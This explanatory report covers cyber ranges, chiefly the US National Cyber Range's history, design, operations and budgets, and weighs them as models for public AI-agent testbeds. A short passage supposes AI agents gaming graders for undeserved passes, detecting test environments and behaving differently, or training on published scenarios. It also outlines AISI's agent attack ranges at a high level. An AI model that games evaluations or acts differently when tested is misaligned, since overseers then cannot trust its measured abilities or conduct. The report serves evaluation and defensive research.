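# Cyber ranges as precedents for large public testbeds for AI agents

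## What is a cyber range, and why compare it with a testbed for AI agents?

A cyber range is a closed environment that reproduces computer networks so that people can safely run attacks, defences and training on it. The name comes from military ranges, where soldiers test weapons and train with them. Armed forces, universities and companies use cyber ranges to test equipment, teach staff and study malicious software, and governments have paid for them since the early 2000s. More recently, researchers have put AI agents on them. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. This raises the question of whether cyber ranges are a good model for a public testbed for AI agents. A testbed is a lasting facility where people can test many different systems under controlled conditions.

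Official definitions of a cyber range cover much more than machines. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from a European cybersecurity membership body, describes a platform for representing an organisation's systems, attacks on them, the people who use them, and the outside services they depend on. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards agency, describes a copy of a local network connected to a simulated Internet.

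### A copied office

A firm might have thirty desktop computers, a mail server, a file server, a payroll database and a firewall. To reproduce this network on a cyber range, an operator creates thirty-four virtual machines (computers that exist only as software inside a larger computer), installs the firm's operating systems and mail program on them, and connects them the way the firm does. This is emulation, which means running real software on virtual or physical machines that stand in for the original network. The operator will probably only simulate the Internet beyond the firewall, which means modelling its behaviour in software without running the real programs. For example, a traffic generator can produce plausible web requests without thousands of real websites behind them.

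Fidelity is how closely the copy matches the real office in the respects that matter to the test. For example, a payroll database full of random numbers may be good enough for testing the firewall but useless for testing whether an intruder can recognise the records worth stealing.

A red team then attacks and a blue team defends. Either team can consist of people or programs. Suppose the red team sends a false invoice to one desktop, steals a password there, uses it to log in to the file server, finds the key to the payroll database and copies the data out. The blue team reads the logs and tries to cut off the intruder along the way. NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds a neutral white team as referee. The operators record the exchange so they can later work out when the blue team noticed the attack and how many machines it had lost by then. Finally, they return the equipment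 to a known clean state, a step called sanitisation. An event covers everything from design to clean-up.

A sandbox is a narrower concept, an isolated environment that should keep a program from affecting outside systems. The copied office needs a sandbox around it, but a sandbox can be a single empty machine. The degree of isolation also varies. On SPHERE, a new American research testbed, most experiments keep ordinary web access so that users can download software, and only the riskiest run in full containment (Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson, 2024, *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure*).

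### Why ranges exist

*Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2015), a briefing to the US National Academies by the range's deputy director, gives four reasons to use a range instead of inviting the red team to attack the firm's real office. Some tests could be catastrophic on a live network, so nobody can or should run them there. Advanced methods of attack and defence need a network that is both complex and isolated. Testers need to produce a realistic copy quickly, at whatever scale, fidelity and level of secrecy the test requires. They also need precise control, so that they can return everything to a saved starting point, change the set-up and repeat a complicated test.

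A test can also endanger people outside the office that agrees to it. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, may spread to networks whose owners never agreed to the test. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 75,000 computers around the world within ten minutes, causing cash-machine failures and disrupting airline schedules. USC Viterbi's *USC/UCB ‘Mini-Internet’ Testbed Will Improve Defenses Against Net Attacks* (2003) cited Slammer that October when it announced DETER, a testbed of about 1,000 computers that its builders planned to keep off the Internet. Shankar Sastry, the project's principal investigator at Berkeley, said researchers at the time could test defences against worms only in a few small private facilities, or in computer simulations that represented the Internet poorly.

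Control is useful even when a test isn't dangerous. Suppose the firm compares two firewalls by trying one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Staff open different messages on the two days, and an attacker who failed on Monday has learned something by Tuesday. Any difference in the results could come from the firewalls or from the changed conditions. On a range, the operator can restore the network to its starting state and repeat the same events with the other firewall.

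Terry Benzel, who led DETER, complained that most security testing amounted to "penetrate-and-patch", in which people attack a product for a while and declare it secure if it survives. In USC Information Sciences Institute's *As Cybersecurity Attacks Evolve, More of the World’s Defenders Trust in USC*, she asked for tests that are repeatable, analysable and deterministic, in a setting representative of the real world. These demands conflict somewhat. Real offices are not deterministic, so a range that replays the same staff behaviour every time gives up some realism to be repeatable.

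Ranges also let beginners do things that would otherwise be reckless or illegal. Benzel said the difficulty for teachers is giving students practice without letting them break the university's network or reach the outside world.

### The government-backed ranges

Five facilities backed by government money matter most for the comparison, and they serve rather different people. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes a set of facilities for the US Department of Defense, which grew out of the National Cyber Range that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2009. *PEO STRI’s Persistent Cyber Training Environment Utilized During Cyber Flag 2022 Exercise* (Ryan, 2022) reports that the US Army developed and fielded the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, a training platform accessible from many places. DETERLab, the testbed that came out of the DETER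 project, served researchers and students. Its operators have since moved its users to SPHERE and shut DETERLab down.

For two of the five, the starting year depends on what counts as the start. ExecutiveGov dates the Army platform's first use in a large top-tier exercise to June 2020, but development must have begun earlier. The Estonian centre CR14 opened in April 2019 (Estonian Ministry of Defence, 2019) and became a foundation in 2021, but it traces its military range experience back more than ten years before that.

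| Range | Owner | Starting year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Range Complex | US Department of Defense, through its Test Resource Management Center | 2009, as the National Cyber Range | Testing military systems, training staff, rehearsing missions |
| Persistent Cyber Training Environment | US Army, on behalf of US Cyber Command | In major use from 2020 | Training individuals and teams, rehearsing missions |
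| DETERLab | University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, with partners | 2003 | Research and teaching on defence against network attacks |
| SPHERE (successor to DETERLab) | The same institute, with partner universities | 2023 | Open research and teaching in security and privacy |
| CR14 | Estonian Ministry of Defence | 2019 as a centre, 2021 as a foundation | Exercises, training and product testing for Estonia, NATO and partners |

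### Why an agent needs somewhere to act

Testing a chatbot doesn't require anything like this. A tester can write a list of questions, collect the answers and mark them, and the questions don't change from one test to the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a single-turn evaluation, which consists of a prompt, a response and some grading logic. "Evals" is short for evaluations.

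An agent's actions change its environment, and those changes affect what it can do next. If an agent in the copied office deletes a configuration file at its fourth step, the mail server may be down at its tenth, and the tester wants to see whether the agent notices and how it responds. A list of questions can't test this because later questions don't depend on earlier answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent has to act, observe the consequences and adapt, and that no single response captures this.

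Grading changes too. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but in Anthropic's scheme the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database at the end. So the test needs a database that the agent can write to, and a way to reset it afterwards so that the seat is free for the next agent.

Some test environments imitate the real thing only in part. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, reports that many early studies used static environments made from saved copies of websites. These are cheap and stay the same for everyone, but an agent can't continue if it takes a route that nobody saved. Interactive environments respond to what the agent does. Some run real applications on emulated Android phones, using emulation in the same sense as the copied office.

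Cyber ranges are already used to test how well AI agents can carry out cyber attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents on two purpose-built ranges, one reproducing a corporate network and the other an industrial control system. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The corporate scenario is similar to the payroll theft above, but larger. The agent has to steal credentials, move through a network of many machines and take sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that gets halfway earns partial credit.

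Few outsiders can do the same. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCyberRange* that limited access to open, reproducible ranges with many machines holds back systematic testing of what AI systems can do in an attack. A shared public facility is the obvious remedy. For tests of hacking, it would be a cyber range used by AI agents instead of people. For agents that handle purchases, office work or customers, the range is an analogy, and the builders would have to copy much more than a network.

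### What the two share and where they differ

Cyber ranges and AI testbeds both need realistic copies of complex systems, isolation from the real ones, a dependable reset, a way to measure what happened, and steady upkeep. Upkeep is easier to overlook than the rest because a range can look complete once it is built. Tamburello contrasted traditional ranges, whose equipment changes slowly, with cyber ranges, whose equipment changes rapidly. A ten-year-old copy of an office network would test an attacker's skill against software that the office has since replaced. An AI testbed would have the same problem with every website and application it reproduces, and it would also have to keep up with improving agents.

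A conventional cyber range may be used to test a firewall, a weapon system, a procedure or a group of trainees, whereas an AI testbed is used to test a model together with its harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always measures both working together. A public testbed would therefore have to hold the harness constant or record it, because otherwise two laboratories could correctly report different scores for the same model.

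Tests of AI agents also need more repetition than exercises for people. Ohio Cyber Guardian 2026, described in Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026), brought the National Guard, state agencies and private companies together for four days. Organizers would not reconvene them all the next week to see whether the result held. Testers must repeat runs with agents because the same model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. AISI's corporate scenario uses five independent runs. At that rate, testing seven models under one set of conditions would require thirty-five clean copies of the network.

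A single run shows whether an agent succeeded once, but it gives no good estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed every time, or at least once, over repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Anthropic gives the example of a 75% success rate over three attempts, where the chance of three successes is about 42%. The chance of at least one is about 98%. The lower figure matters to a customer who relies on the agent every day, and the higher one to a defender worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

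The last difference is that an AI agent may adapt to the test, and experience with cyber ranges probably helps least here. A firewall with fixed settings treats a copied office the same as a real one. Trainees do adapt, but that is usually the purpose of their training. Even so, measuring them is hard. Zach Tudor of Idaho National Laboratory asked, "How do you measure something when it’s evolving?" when discussing how to judge a cybersecurity team's progress as AI changes the threats.

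An agent's adaptation can spoil the measurement itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a customer-service test, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although the customer would have been better off. That case was benign, but an agent could as easily find a loophole in the grader and earn a pass it didn't deserve. It might also detect that the copied office is a copy and behave differently than it would in a real one. Or its developer might train the next model on the range's published scenarios, and a high score could then reflect only that training on those thirty-four machines.

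## How was the National Cyber Range built, and how does it work?

Among the government-backed ranges, the National Cyber Range has a good public record of what its builders wanted and what they built. They started from complaints about older ranges. *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*, a 2009 slide deck by Michael VanPutte, who managed the programme for DARPA, describes ranges where staff configured every machine by hand and scheduled tests months in advance. Such a range ran one test at a time, at one level of secrecy, and customers had to bring everything they needed. Testers even modified the system under test to make it work on an unrealistic testbed, which undermined the test.

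Contaminated equipment was another problem. Aviation Week's *Whatever Happened to Darpa’s Cyber Range?* reports that contamination ruined an expensive test of an exotic virus at a military cyber range in Texas after someone forgot to clean the equipment, and that this happened several times.

### From a White House initiative to a working range

In 2008, the Bush administration signed the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a government-wide programme to defend American networks. According to AFCEA, the publisher of *Signal* magazine, the initiative required a dedicated testbed for checking security systems and sharing research data. DARPA had already asked for ideas in November 2007 (Internet Domain Registry, *What does a National Cyber Range do?*, 2009), and on 5 May 2008 it published a call for proposals (BAA 08-43) with a deadline of 30 June. *Pentagon Wants Cyberwar Range*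 (Shachtman, 2008) reported that the order came directly from Congress, which had not given DARPA a project in this way since the dawn of the space age. DARPA did not yet have money for the range in its budget.

In January 2009 DARPA chose seven teams to spend eight months on detailed engineering plans. The teams were led by BAE Systems, General Dynamics, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, SAIC and SPARTA (DARPA, 2009). A year later DARPA kept two, Lockheed Martin and APL, and paid each to build a working prototype. In a third phase, the winner would finish the range and put up a building for it, according to APL's *APL Receives $24.7 Million to Build Prototype Cyber Range*. VanPutte's schedule allowed up to 24 months for that construction.

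In September 2011 DARPA departed from the programme's plan and gave Lockheed Martin a contract for a "Phase II-B". The tasks in the award notice, DARPA's *National Cyber Range Phase II-B* (2011), suggest that the prototype wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin had to correct the remaining deficiencies from the second phase's independent verification and any hardware or software faults that kept the prototype from running robustly. It also had to complete the security accreditation, run experiments for clients and work out a business model. The notice doesn't itemise the deficiencies, so it's hard to tell whether they were serious or routine for a large engineering project.

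Defense Daily's *Lockheed Moves Forward On Development Of National Cyber Range* described the new phase as operation and beta testing, meaning trial use by real customers. The range hosted seven large experiments for several defence organisations that year, according to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012), which DARPA supplied. In October 2012 DARPA handed the range to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The Pentagon therefore seems to have inherited an improved prototype on Lockheed Martin's premises in Orlando, Florida, rather than the purpose-built facility originally planned.

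The range's operator was still undecided while the two prototypes were under construction. VanPutte said in an interview at the time, for Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures*, that DARPA would not run the range itself and that the eventual owner did not have to be the Department of Defense. He also wanted other testbeds to be able to use the tools.

### What DARPA asked for and what it got

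Some of DARPA's requests were very ambitious. The agency wanted "replicants", programs that would stand in for the network's human users, because many attacks succeed only when a person does something careless, such as opening the false invoice in the copied office. According to Shachtman, a replicant would have to work a keyboard and mouse, use all the common desktop applications and log in with a military identity card. Replicants would play different roles, respond to one another without a script, and change their behaviour when the network came under attack or the military's alert level rose. DARPA wanted human-level behaviour on 80% of all events, meaning individual occurrences on the network rather than whole tests. The passages Shachtman quoted include no method for judging whether a replicant had reached that level.

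DARPA also wanted to copy unfamiliar machines quickly. In VanPutte's example, a customer would hand over a machine and within four hours receive a virtual machine that reproduced all its hardware down to the individual instruction. VanPutte called this a really hard challenge. It is much harder than setting up an ordinary virtual machine, which imitates a standard computer whose behaviour engineers already know. A computer inside a weapon may contain unusual chips, and the copy has to respond to each instruction as those chips would.

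Another request was that testers be able to speed up a test to get results sooner, or slow it down to study an attack and try alternatives.

In 2015 and 2016, the range's managers described the finished range to potential customers. The main accounts are *The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015), a briefing by the range's director; the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, the official web page at the time; and National Cyber Range (2016), a slide deck by the range's team. In these accounts, a node is any device on the network.

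| Feature | What DARPA wanted | What the managers described in 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a test | 10,000 nodes or more | Up to 40,000 virtual nodes |
| Time to build a network | Under two hours for 10,000 nodes | Hours or days, instead of weeks or months |
| Tests side by side | Several, at different levels of secrecy | Up to four, at different levels of secrecy |
| Unfamiliar machines | A virtual copy within four hours | Customers can connect the real machine |
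| Human users | Replicants with human-level behaviour on 80% of events | Custom traffic, with realistic web and email clients |
| Control over time | Faster or slower than real time | No mention |

DARPA got the scale and the parallel tests it wanted, but apparently not the ability to copy unfamiliar machines quickly, the control over time, or anything as capable as the replicants. The briefings don't mention these features. They may still have existed, but the managers were trying to attract customers and had good reason to advertise whatever worked.

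The figure of 40,000 is a stated maximum. The March 2016 slides claim only "thousands" of virtual nodes, and they give the same figure for the large training exercises that the range had actually supported.

### The four hard problems

The National Cyber Range team labelled four capabilities as DARPA's "hard problems": running tests at different classification levels at the same time, rapid emulation, automation and sanitisation.

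The National Cyber Range divides its equipment into as many as four independent testbeds, each with its own classification level, so one customer can test a secret weapon while another tests an unclassified firewall. An older range protected all its equipment at the level of the most secret material on it, so those two customers would have had to take turns. The Defense Intelligence Agency has accredited the National Cyber Range up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. According to Christensen, the Orlando building guarantees room for only two independent events on site, so some customers may have to connect from elsewhere when all four testbeds are busy.

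The managers call this design Multiple Independent Levels of Security, but their briefings explain little about how it works. APL's losing prototype is better documented, because two of its engineers presented its control system at a research workshop. *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (Rosenstein and Corvese, 2012) describes running each experiment inside a "container", here a group of machines set aside for it. A layer-1 switch, which makes or breaks the physical connection between cables, connects the machines within each container. Because the wiring keeps experiments apart, a mistake in a firewall's rules can't connect them.

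The engineers assumed that malicious software would take over the containers, so they gave each container its own experiment controller, which the range destroyed along with the container. A guard between each container and the range's central controls let through only very specific requests. Changing the wiring took several components, so that none could start, plan and execute a change by itself. One received the request, another used a fixed template to produce a list of steps that included the security checks, and another carried out those steps in order. The system still had to trust people, and Rosenstein and Corvese conceded that an insider with enough access could leak data and alter the logs. Lockheed Martin's range may separate its tests by other means.

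Rapid emulation relies on stored configurations, which DARPA called recipes. A recipe specifies a type of machine, including its operating system, applications and settings. To reproduce a headquarters with 3,000 similar desktops, an operator needs one desktop recipe and software that can deploy it 3,000 times under different names and addresses. Ferguson, Tall and Olsen (2014), in *National Cyber Range Overview*, describe a mixture of many virtual machines, some physical hardware and emulated traffic. Real equipment is more faithful, but 40,000 pieces of it would be too expensive, so the operator can use it only in the few places where it matters.

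Software does the wiring, installation and checking that technicians used to do by hand. Christensen credits this automation with cutting preparation from weeks or months to hours or days. He gives no timings for particular events, and planning before the build still involves a series of meetings, so a customer shouldn't expect to run a test the day after requesting it. Automation is probably just as important for making tests repeatable. A technician who configures several hundred machines twice will make different mistakes each time, and those mistakes can look like differences between the products under test.

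Sanitisation has to work even on machines that have run malicious code nobody has analysed. Reinstalling the operating system isn't always enough, because some malicious code can hide in firmware, the software built into a device's chips. The range's managers say that their tools leave no trace of the testbed or its data, and that equipment used in one event can be reused in another at a different classification level. They don't describe how the tools handle firmware, or how often an independent party checks the result.

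The range's other capabilities depend heavily on reliable cleaning, which lets all events share one pool of equipment. If staff couldn't clean a machine after a Top Secret test, they would have to keep it for Top Secret work permanently, and a range with four testbeds would need four separate stocks of equipment.

### One event from start to finish

Suppose a Navy office is buying a ground station for a surveillance drone and wants to know whether an intruder in the base's office network could interfere with a flight.

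The office first contacts the range, then meets several times with its test directors and technical experts to settle the scope. The office also decides how much of the work to hand over. At a minimum, the range's staff deliver a verified network and clean up afterwards. At most, they do nearly everything and the office only reviews progress. The range's director keeps a list of events under discussion and a schedule of confirmed events, and events move from the list to the schedule at a monthly review.

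Before anyone builds a network, the office can hold a cyber table-top. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) describes this as a cheap, low-technology war game that demands a lot of thought. Some participants plan attacks on the ground station, and others work out what each attack would do to the mission. Because range time is scarce, they then sort the threats by risk to decide which ones to test there. A route from the office network to the flight controls may deserve a test on the range, an unusual weakness in a supplier's software may need detailed analysis first, and a defaced welcome page may pose too little risk to the mission to be tested.

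Next the customer and the staff write down the event's goals, their assumptions, the outputs they want and the data they must collect. They design a blue network for the friendly side, a red one for the attackers and a gray one for neutral systems such as the public Internet. All this goes into a test specification, which the range's software can use.

Automated tools then build the environment. One determines which machines the event needs and takes them from the common pool. Others wire the hardware together, then install and configure the software. The staff verify that the result matches the specification. The ground station's real console can join the network as a "black box", a device connected without knowledge of its internals. This doesn't require a new security accreditation.

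An idle network would make the intruder too easy to spot, so the staff add traffic, such as email and web browsing by simulated sailors. They also install sensors to record what the office asked to measure. When everything works, the range is "hot", meaning ready to start.

During execution, a red team tries to move from the office network to the ground station while defenders try to stop it. Participants can sit in the range's secure rooms or connect over a protected military network. Between attempts, staff can restore a saved checkpoint and change a firewall rule. Christensen says a range should make it quick to vary conditions across hundreds of scenarios.

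Afterwards the staff analyse the data and write a report. If the red team found five weaknesses, the office still has to learn which of them could affect a flight, so that it can fix those first. The data belong to the customer, and the range releases them only with the customer's approval. Finally, the sanitisation tool cleans the machines and returns them to the pool.

### What the managers learned

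By 2016 the range had been in regular use for over three years, and its managers presented ten lessons at two defence-industry conferences. About half are about the customer's testing, and the rest are about running the range. The lessons are advice from experienced people, supported by examples but no statistics on outcomes. The managers also had a service to promote, and one of the presentations ended with an invitation to a customer day.

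The slides list "start small and grow" first, and give the example of the Navy's aviation command. The command began with one test of its Triton drone while the team behind the P-8A patrol aircraft watched. That test showed how complicated it was to write security requirements. The command then held a table-top exercise covering several related systems, sent each system to the range for further testing, and planned to test them all together at the end. If it had begun with the combined test, it would probably have struggled to tell which system had caused a failure.

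Other advice to customers follows the same logic. Testing should begin early enough to influence a system's design, because problems found late are expensive to fix. Tabletop exercises help customers choose what to test. Testers should ask how an attack would affect the mission. They should also include the military units that would defend the system in service, because the system may rely on protection from an outside provider, and nobody may have checked whether that protection works in practice.

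The managers' most surprising finding was that the typical customer didn't want to rent the range's large stock of computers. Most wanted what the managers called "test and training as a service", in which specialists design the event, generate traffic, install sensors, supply a red team, analyse the data and write the report. Christensen had already called the workforce the range's most valuable resource. The finding reflects a selection effect, since customers who only needed ordinary computers could find them elsewhere with less paperwork. Even so, it suggests that many organisations can't run a good test by themselves, however much equipment they have. In two further lessons, the managers describe the staff needed as people from several disciplines, including operations, engineering and networking, who understand both attack and defence.

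Reusable content makes this service practical. The range's team kept a library that included the Internet's address system, several versions of Microsoft's Exchange mail server, webmail, shops, and tools for hiding a user's identity. An attacker's route may pass through any of these, and a team that had to rebuild them for each event would spend most of its time on background systems. The managers grouped automated verification and sanitisation with reusable content in the same lesson, because a stored component saves time only if staff can trust that it works and is clean.

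The tenth lesson was that "connectivity makes range location irrelevant". The range had supported thousands of remote users in major exercises, on networks with hundreds of separate sections. In March 2016 the Navy also scheduled a pilot test that linked the range with four naval centres and with Navy and Army red teams. The pilot was partly meant to show what the test environment lacked before the first proper assessment that September.

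### From one range to several

The Pentagon built more sites outside Orlando mainly because one range couldn't meet demand. Defense Daily's *Amid Heavy Operational Tempo, Lockheed Martin Awarded Extension For National Cyber Range* reports that training needs had nearly used up the operator's contract. OODA Loop's *National Cyber Ranges* later counted five working ranges, in Orlando, Hawaii, Alabama and Massachusetts and at Patuxent River in Maryland, and called them overwhelmed. Three more were on the way: one in Charleston, South Carolina, one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second at Patuxent River.

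The Navy opened its new Patuxent River range in October 2023. Executive Gov (2023) called it the fourth of its kind, after Eglin, Orlando and Charleston. OODA Loop's list differs, perhaps because the two sources counted different types of facilities.

The four sites specialise. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity*, Patuxent River covers aircraft and their subsystems, Charleston covers ships and submarines, Eglin covers Air Force work, and Orlando covers the training of operational forces. They share a core architecture and toolset, so a test can extend over several sites. The tenth lesson has limits, though, because people and virtual machines can be anywhere, but a test that needs radio equipment or aircraft parts has to take place where someone can install them. NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent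 River* advertises radio-frequency devices and "hardware-in-the-loop", which means connecting real components to an otherwise artificial system.

Opening dates do not reliably show when a site began work. Eglin was already on the 2023 lists, but its leaders did not cut the ribbon on the facility there until 25 June 2026 (King, 2026, *NCRC*). Charleston was on the same lists, and *Lockheed Martin Selected To Support National Cyber Range Complex Charleston* (Petersen, 2024) reported a new support contract for it in July 2024.

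According to the Test Resource Management Center, a secure network connects the sites of today's National Cyber Range Complex. The number of sites is a little uncertain, but a March 2026 copy of the complex's Wikipedia article lists seven: Orlando, Charleston, Fort Walton Beach (the town beside Eglin), Patuxent River, Huntsville in Alabama, Augusta in Georgia, and Oahu in Hawaii.

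## What does a range cost to build, run and keep up?

In 2011 Reuters estimated the total cost of developing the National Cyber Range at $130 million. Three DARPA contracts, worth $66.3 million together, account for about half of that. Lockheed Martin received $30.8 million and APL $24.7 million to build competing prototypes, and Lockheed Martin then received $10.8 million to fix and try out its prototype in the beta phase. The other $64 million or so must include the seven first-phase contracts, which bought engineering plans but no working range, and presumably DARPA's own management and independent checks.

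A second range could cost much less or much more. DARPA's total includes the losing prototype and research into tools that didn't exist yet. Lockheed Martin's two contracts, $41.6 million together, are probably closer to the cost of the range that the Pentagon took over in 2012. But those contracts probably didn't pay for a new building, since the range stayed on the company's premises.

The Pentagon's later plan to build more ranges allows another estimate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), which explains one line of the research budget to Congress, sets out $206 million for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 (October 2017 to September 2022). The money would equip, connect, accredit and staff new sites. The Pentagon expected to end up with well over four times the original range's capacity, so it was adding the equivalent of more than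 three ranges at less than about $70 million each. The real cost may have been higher, because this estimate is based on a plan and leaves out any expansion money from fiscal 2017.

The schedule seems to have slipped. Planned funding for new capacity fell from $56 million in fiscal 2018 to $21 million in fiscal 2022, which suggests that the planners expected to finish most of the building by then. But HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, a page from a commercial database of government budgets and contracts, shows the sites at Charleston and Patuxent River reaching full capability only in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The budget line that pays for the ranges received about $412 million over those five years, against the $420 million planned in 2017, so a shortage of money does not obviously explain the delay.

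### Running costs

That line is programme element 0605100D8Z, the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability. It pays for the National Cyber Range, for secure networks that link more than a hundred test sites, and for Regional Service Delivery Points, which are banks of computers at other locations that can host virtual networks for cyber tests. The line's total is therefore more than the range itself costs, although some of the rest is spent on rather similar things.

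The table gives separate figures for the range where the budget exhibits do. Those for 2014 and 2015 come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), and those for 2016 to 2018 come from the 2017 exhibit. The totals for the whole budget line come from HigherGov up to 2024, and the last three come from the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). The Department of War is the Pentagon's current name.

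| Fiscal year | National Cyber Range ($ million) | Whole line ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| 2015 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
| 2016 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| 2017 | 20.8 (planned) | 65.1 |
| 2018 | 20.0, plus 56.1 for new capacity (requested) | 90.3 |
| 2022 | – | 70.2 |
| 2023 | – | 188.7 |
| 2024 | – | 175.1 |
| 2025 | – | 192.3 |
| 2026 | – | 189.7, plus 250.0 under a separate law |
| 2027 | – | 234.7 (requested) |

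The original range cost about $10 million a year to run at first and about $20 million a year from fiscal 2016. At the later rate, two years of operation cost nearly as much as Lockheed Martin's two development contracts, which totaled $41.6 million.

The range's share of the budget line has varied too much to give a reliable estimate of today's spending on ranges. It was 36% in fiscal 2014 and 50% in fiscal 2016. In the fiscal 2018 request it was 22%, or 84% if the new capacity is included. Applying these shares to the $234.7 million requested for fiscal 2027 gives estimates from $52 million to $196 million.

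The line grew by a factor of 2.7 in fiscal 2023, and the reason isn't clear from the published totals. New ranges are a plausible cause. The Navy opened its range at Patuxent River in October 2023, the first month of fiscal 2024, so the bills for equipping it probably came in fiscal 2023. But HigherGov's summary of the line also lists cloud storage, software that uses AI to analyse test data, and more network connections, some of them overseas. The total stayed above $170 million in each of the next two years, so the increase probably came from permanent new work or the much higher cost of running a larger complex, rather than from a single construction bill.

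For fiscal 2026, HigherGov lists the request as $210.9 million, and Congress provided $189.7 million in the ordinary budget. The Department of War planned to spend another $250 million under Public Law 119-21, the budget reconciliation law of July 2025, bringing the total to $439.7 million. The exhibit doesn't give the purpose of the extra money. It also shows no comparable addition for fiscal 2027, so comparing only the two totals would wrongly suggest that the programme was being cut in half.

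### Contract ceilings and actual spending

Martin (2021) reported in GovConWire, a contracting news site, that fourteen companies had won places on an Army contract worth up to $2.41 billion to support the National Cyber Range Complex until July 2031. They compete for individual orders to plan events, secure the sites, and operate and modernise the equipment. The $2.41 billion is the figure most likely to mislead, because it is the most the Army may order over ten years, and the Army can order far less.

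So far, the Army has committed only a small part of the contract's ceiling. Sweetspot's *National Cyber Range Complex Event Planning, Operations and Support*, a page from a commercial contract tracker, showed $91.1 million in obligations by mid-2026. That is less than 4% of the ceiling, with about half of the contract's ten years gone. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay for particular work, so it is much closer to spending than a ceiling is. Sweetspot's total is unofficial and may miss recent orders, but the true total would have to be thirteen times as large for the Army to be halfway to the ceiling.

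The budget line supports the same conclusion, because spending $2.41 billion evenly over ten years would take $241 million a year, more than the whole line received in any year from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The line also has to pay for networks and computers. The Army may have set the ceiling high so that it wouldn't need a new competition if demand surged.

The Persistent Cyber Training Environment, the Army-built platform for training military cyber teams, has a similar contract and a clearer budget. HigherGov links it to a separate budget line, Cyber Training Environment, for which the Department of War lists $149.1 million in fiscal 2025, $125.0 million in fiscal 2026 and a request for $120.8 million in fiscal 2027. Planned improvements for fiscal 2026 included automated helpdesk support, faster creation of practice networks, more convincing simulated users and automated opponents. Several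 of these would presumably reduce staff's manual work.

The $149.1 million may not be the training platform's whole cost, because some of U.S. Cyber Command's separate procurement budget for hardware, software and licences may also go to it. It is still about seven times the National Cyber Range's own budget in fiscal 2017, before allowing for inflation. The range mostly builds a network for one event and then wipes it, while the training platform has to be available continuously to people in many places.

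The platform's programme office, the same Army office that buys support for the ranges, uses a contract called TRIDENT (HigherGov). Its published value of $957.7 million is again best read as a limit. At the fiscal 2026 rate, funding for the whole Cyber Training Environment line would take nearly eight years to add up to that amount.

### What one event costs

The exhibits don't give a price per event, but it can be estimated. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 140 events on the National Cyber Range between October 2012 and May 2017, or about 30 a year. According to Nextgov's *Lockheed Clinches $82.5 Million Sole-Source Cyber Range Deal*, Lockheed Martin's contract to run the range was worth $82.5 million over five years, or $16.5 million a year. That comes to roughly $550,000 an event.

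According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), an event normally took a week to set up, a week or two to run, and another week to analyze. The half million dollars therefore paid for three or four weeks on part of the range, including the staff to run it.

This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, partly because the number of events is uncertain. The 2017 exhibit gives a running total of 140 events in May 2017, but elsewhere it says the range had already passed 140 by the end of fiscal 2016. If the second statement is right, the range hosted at least 35 events a year and the price falls to about $470,000 per event. The $82.5 million is also a ceiling, and the contract covered research and new range technology as well as running events.

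The range's actual budget is a useful check. The range had $10.0 million in fiscal 2014 and hosted 20 events, or $500,000 per event. In fiscal 2016 it had $19.7 million and hosted 58, or about $340,000 each. If it hosted eight events in fiscal 2013, as the 2014 exhibit suggests, that leaves more than 50 for fiscal 2015, at about $200,000 each.

These falling prices may reflect smaller events rather than a more efficient range. The 20 events in fiscal 2014 used 82% of available capacity, or about 4% each. The 58 events in fiscal 2016 used 125% of the capacity originally installed, or about 2% each. The two baselines may differ slightly, but the average event seems to have shrunk by about half. An exercise with thousands of remote participants and a short malware test each count as one event, so dividing a budget by the number of events may not show what any particular customer's test costs.

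The average also leaves out several costs. Customers have to pay their own engineers and supply the system under test, and the government employs people to oversee the range. The cost of building the range is left out too. Spreading the $130 million over ten years at 30 events a year would add about $430,000 per event and bring the total close to $1 million.

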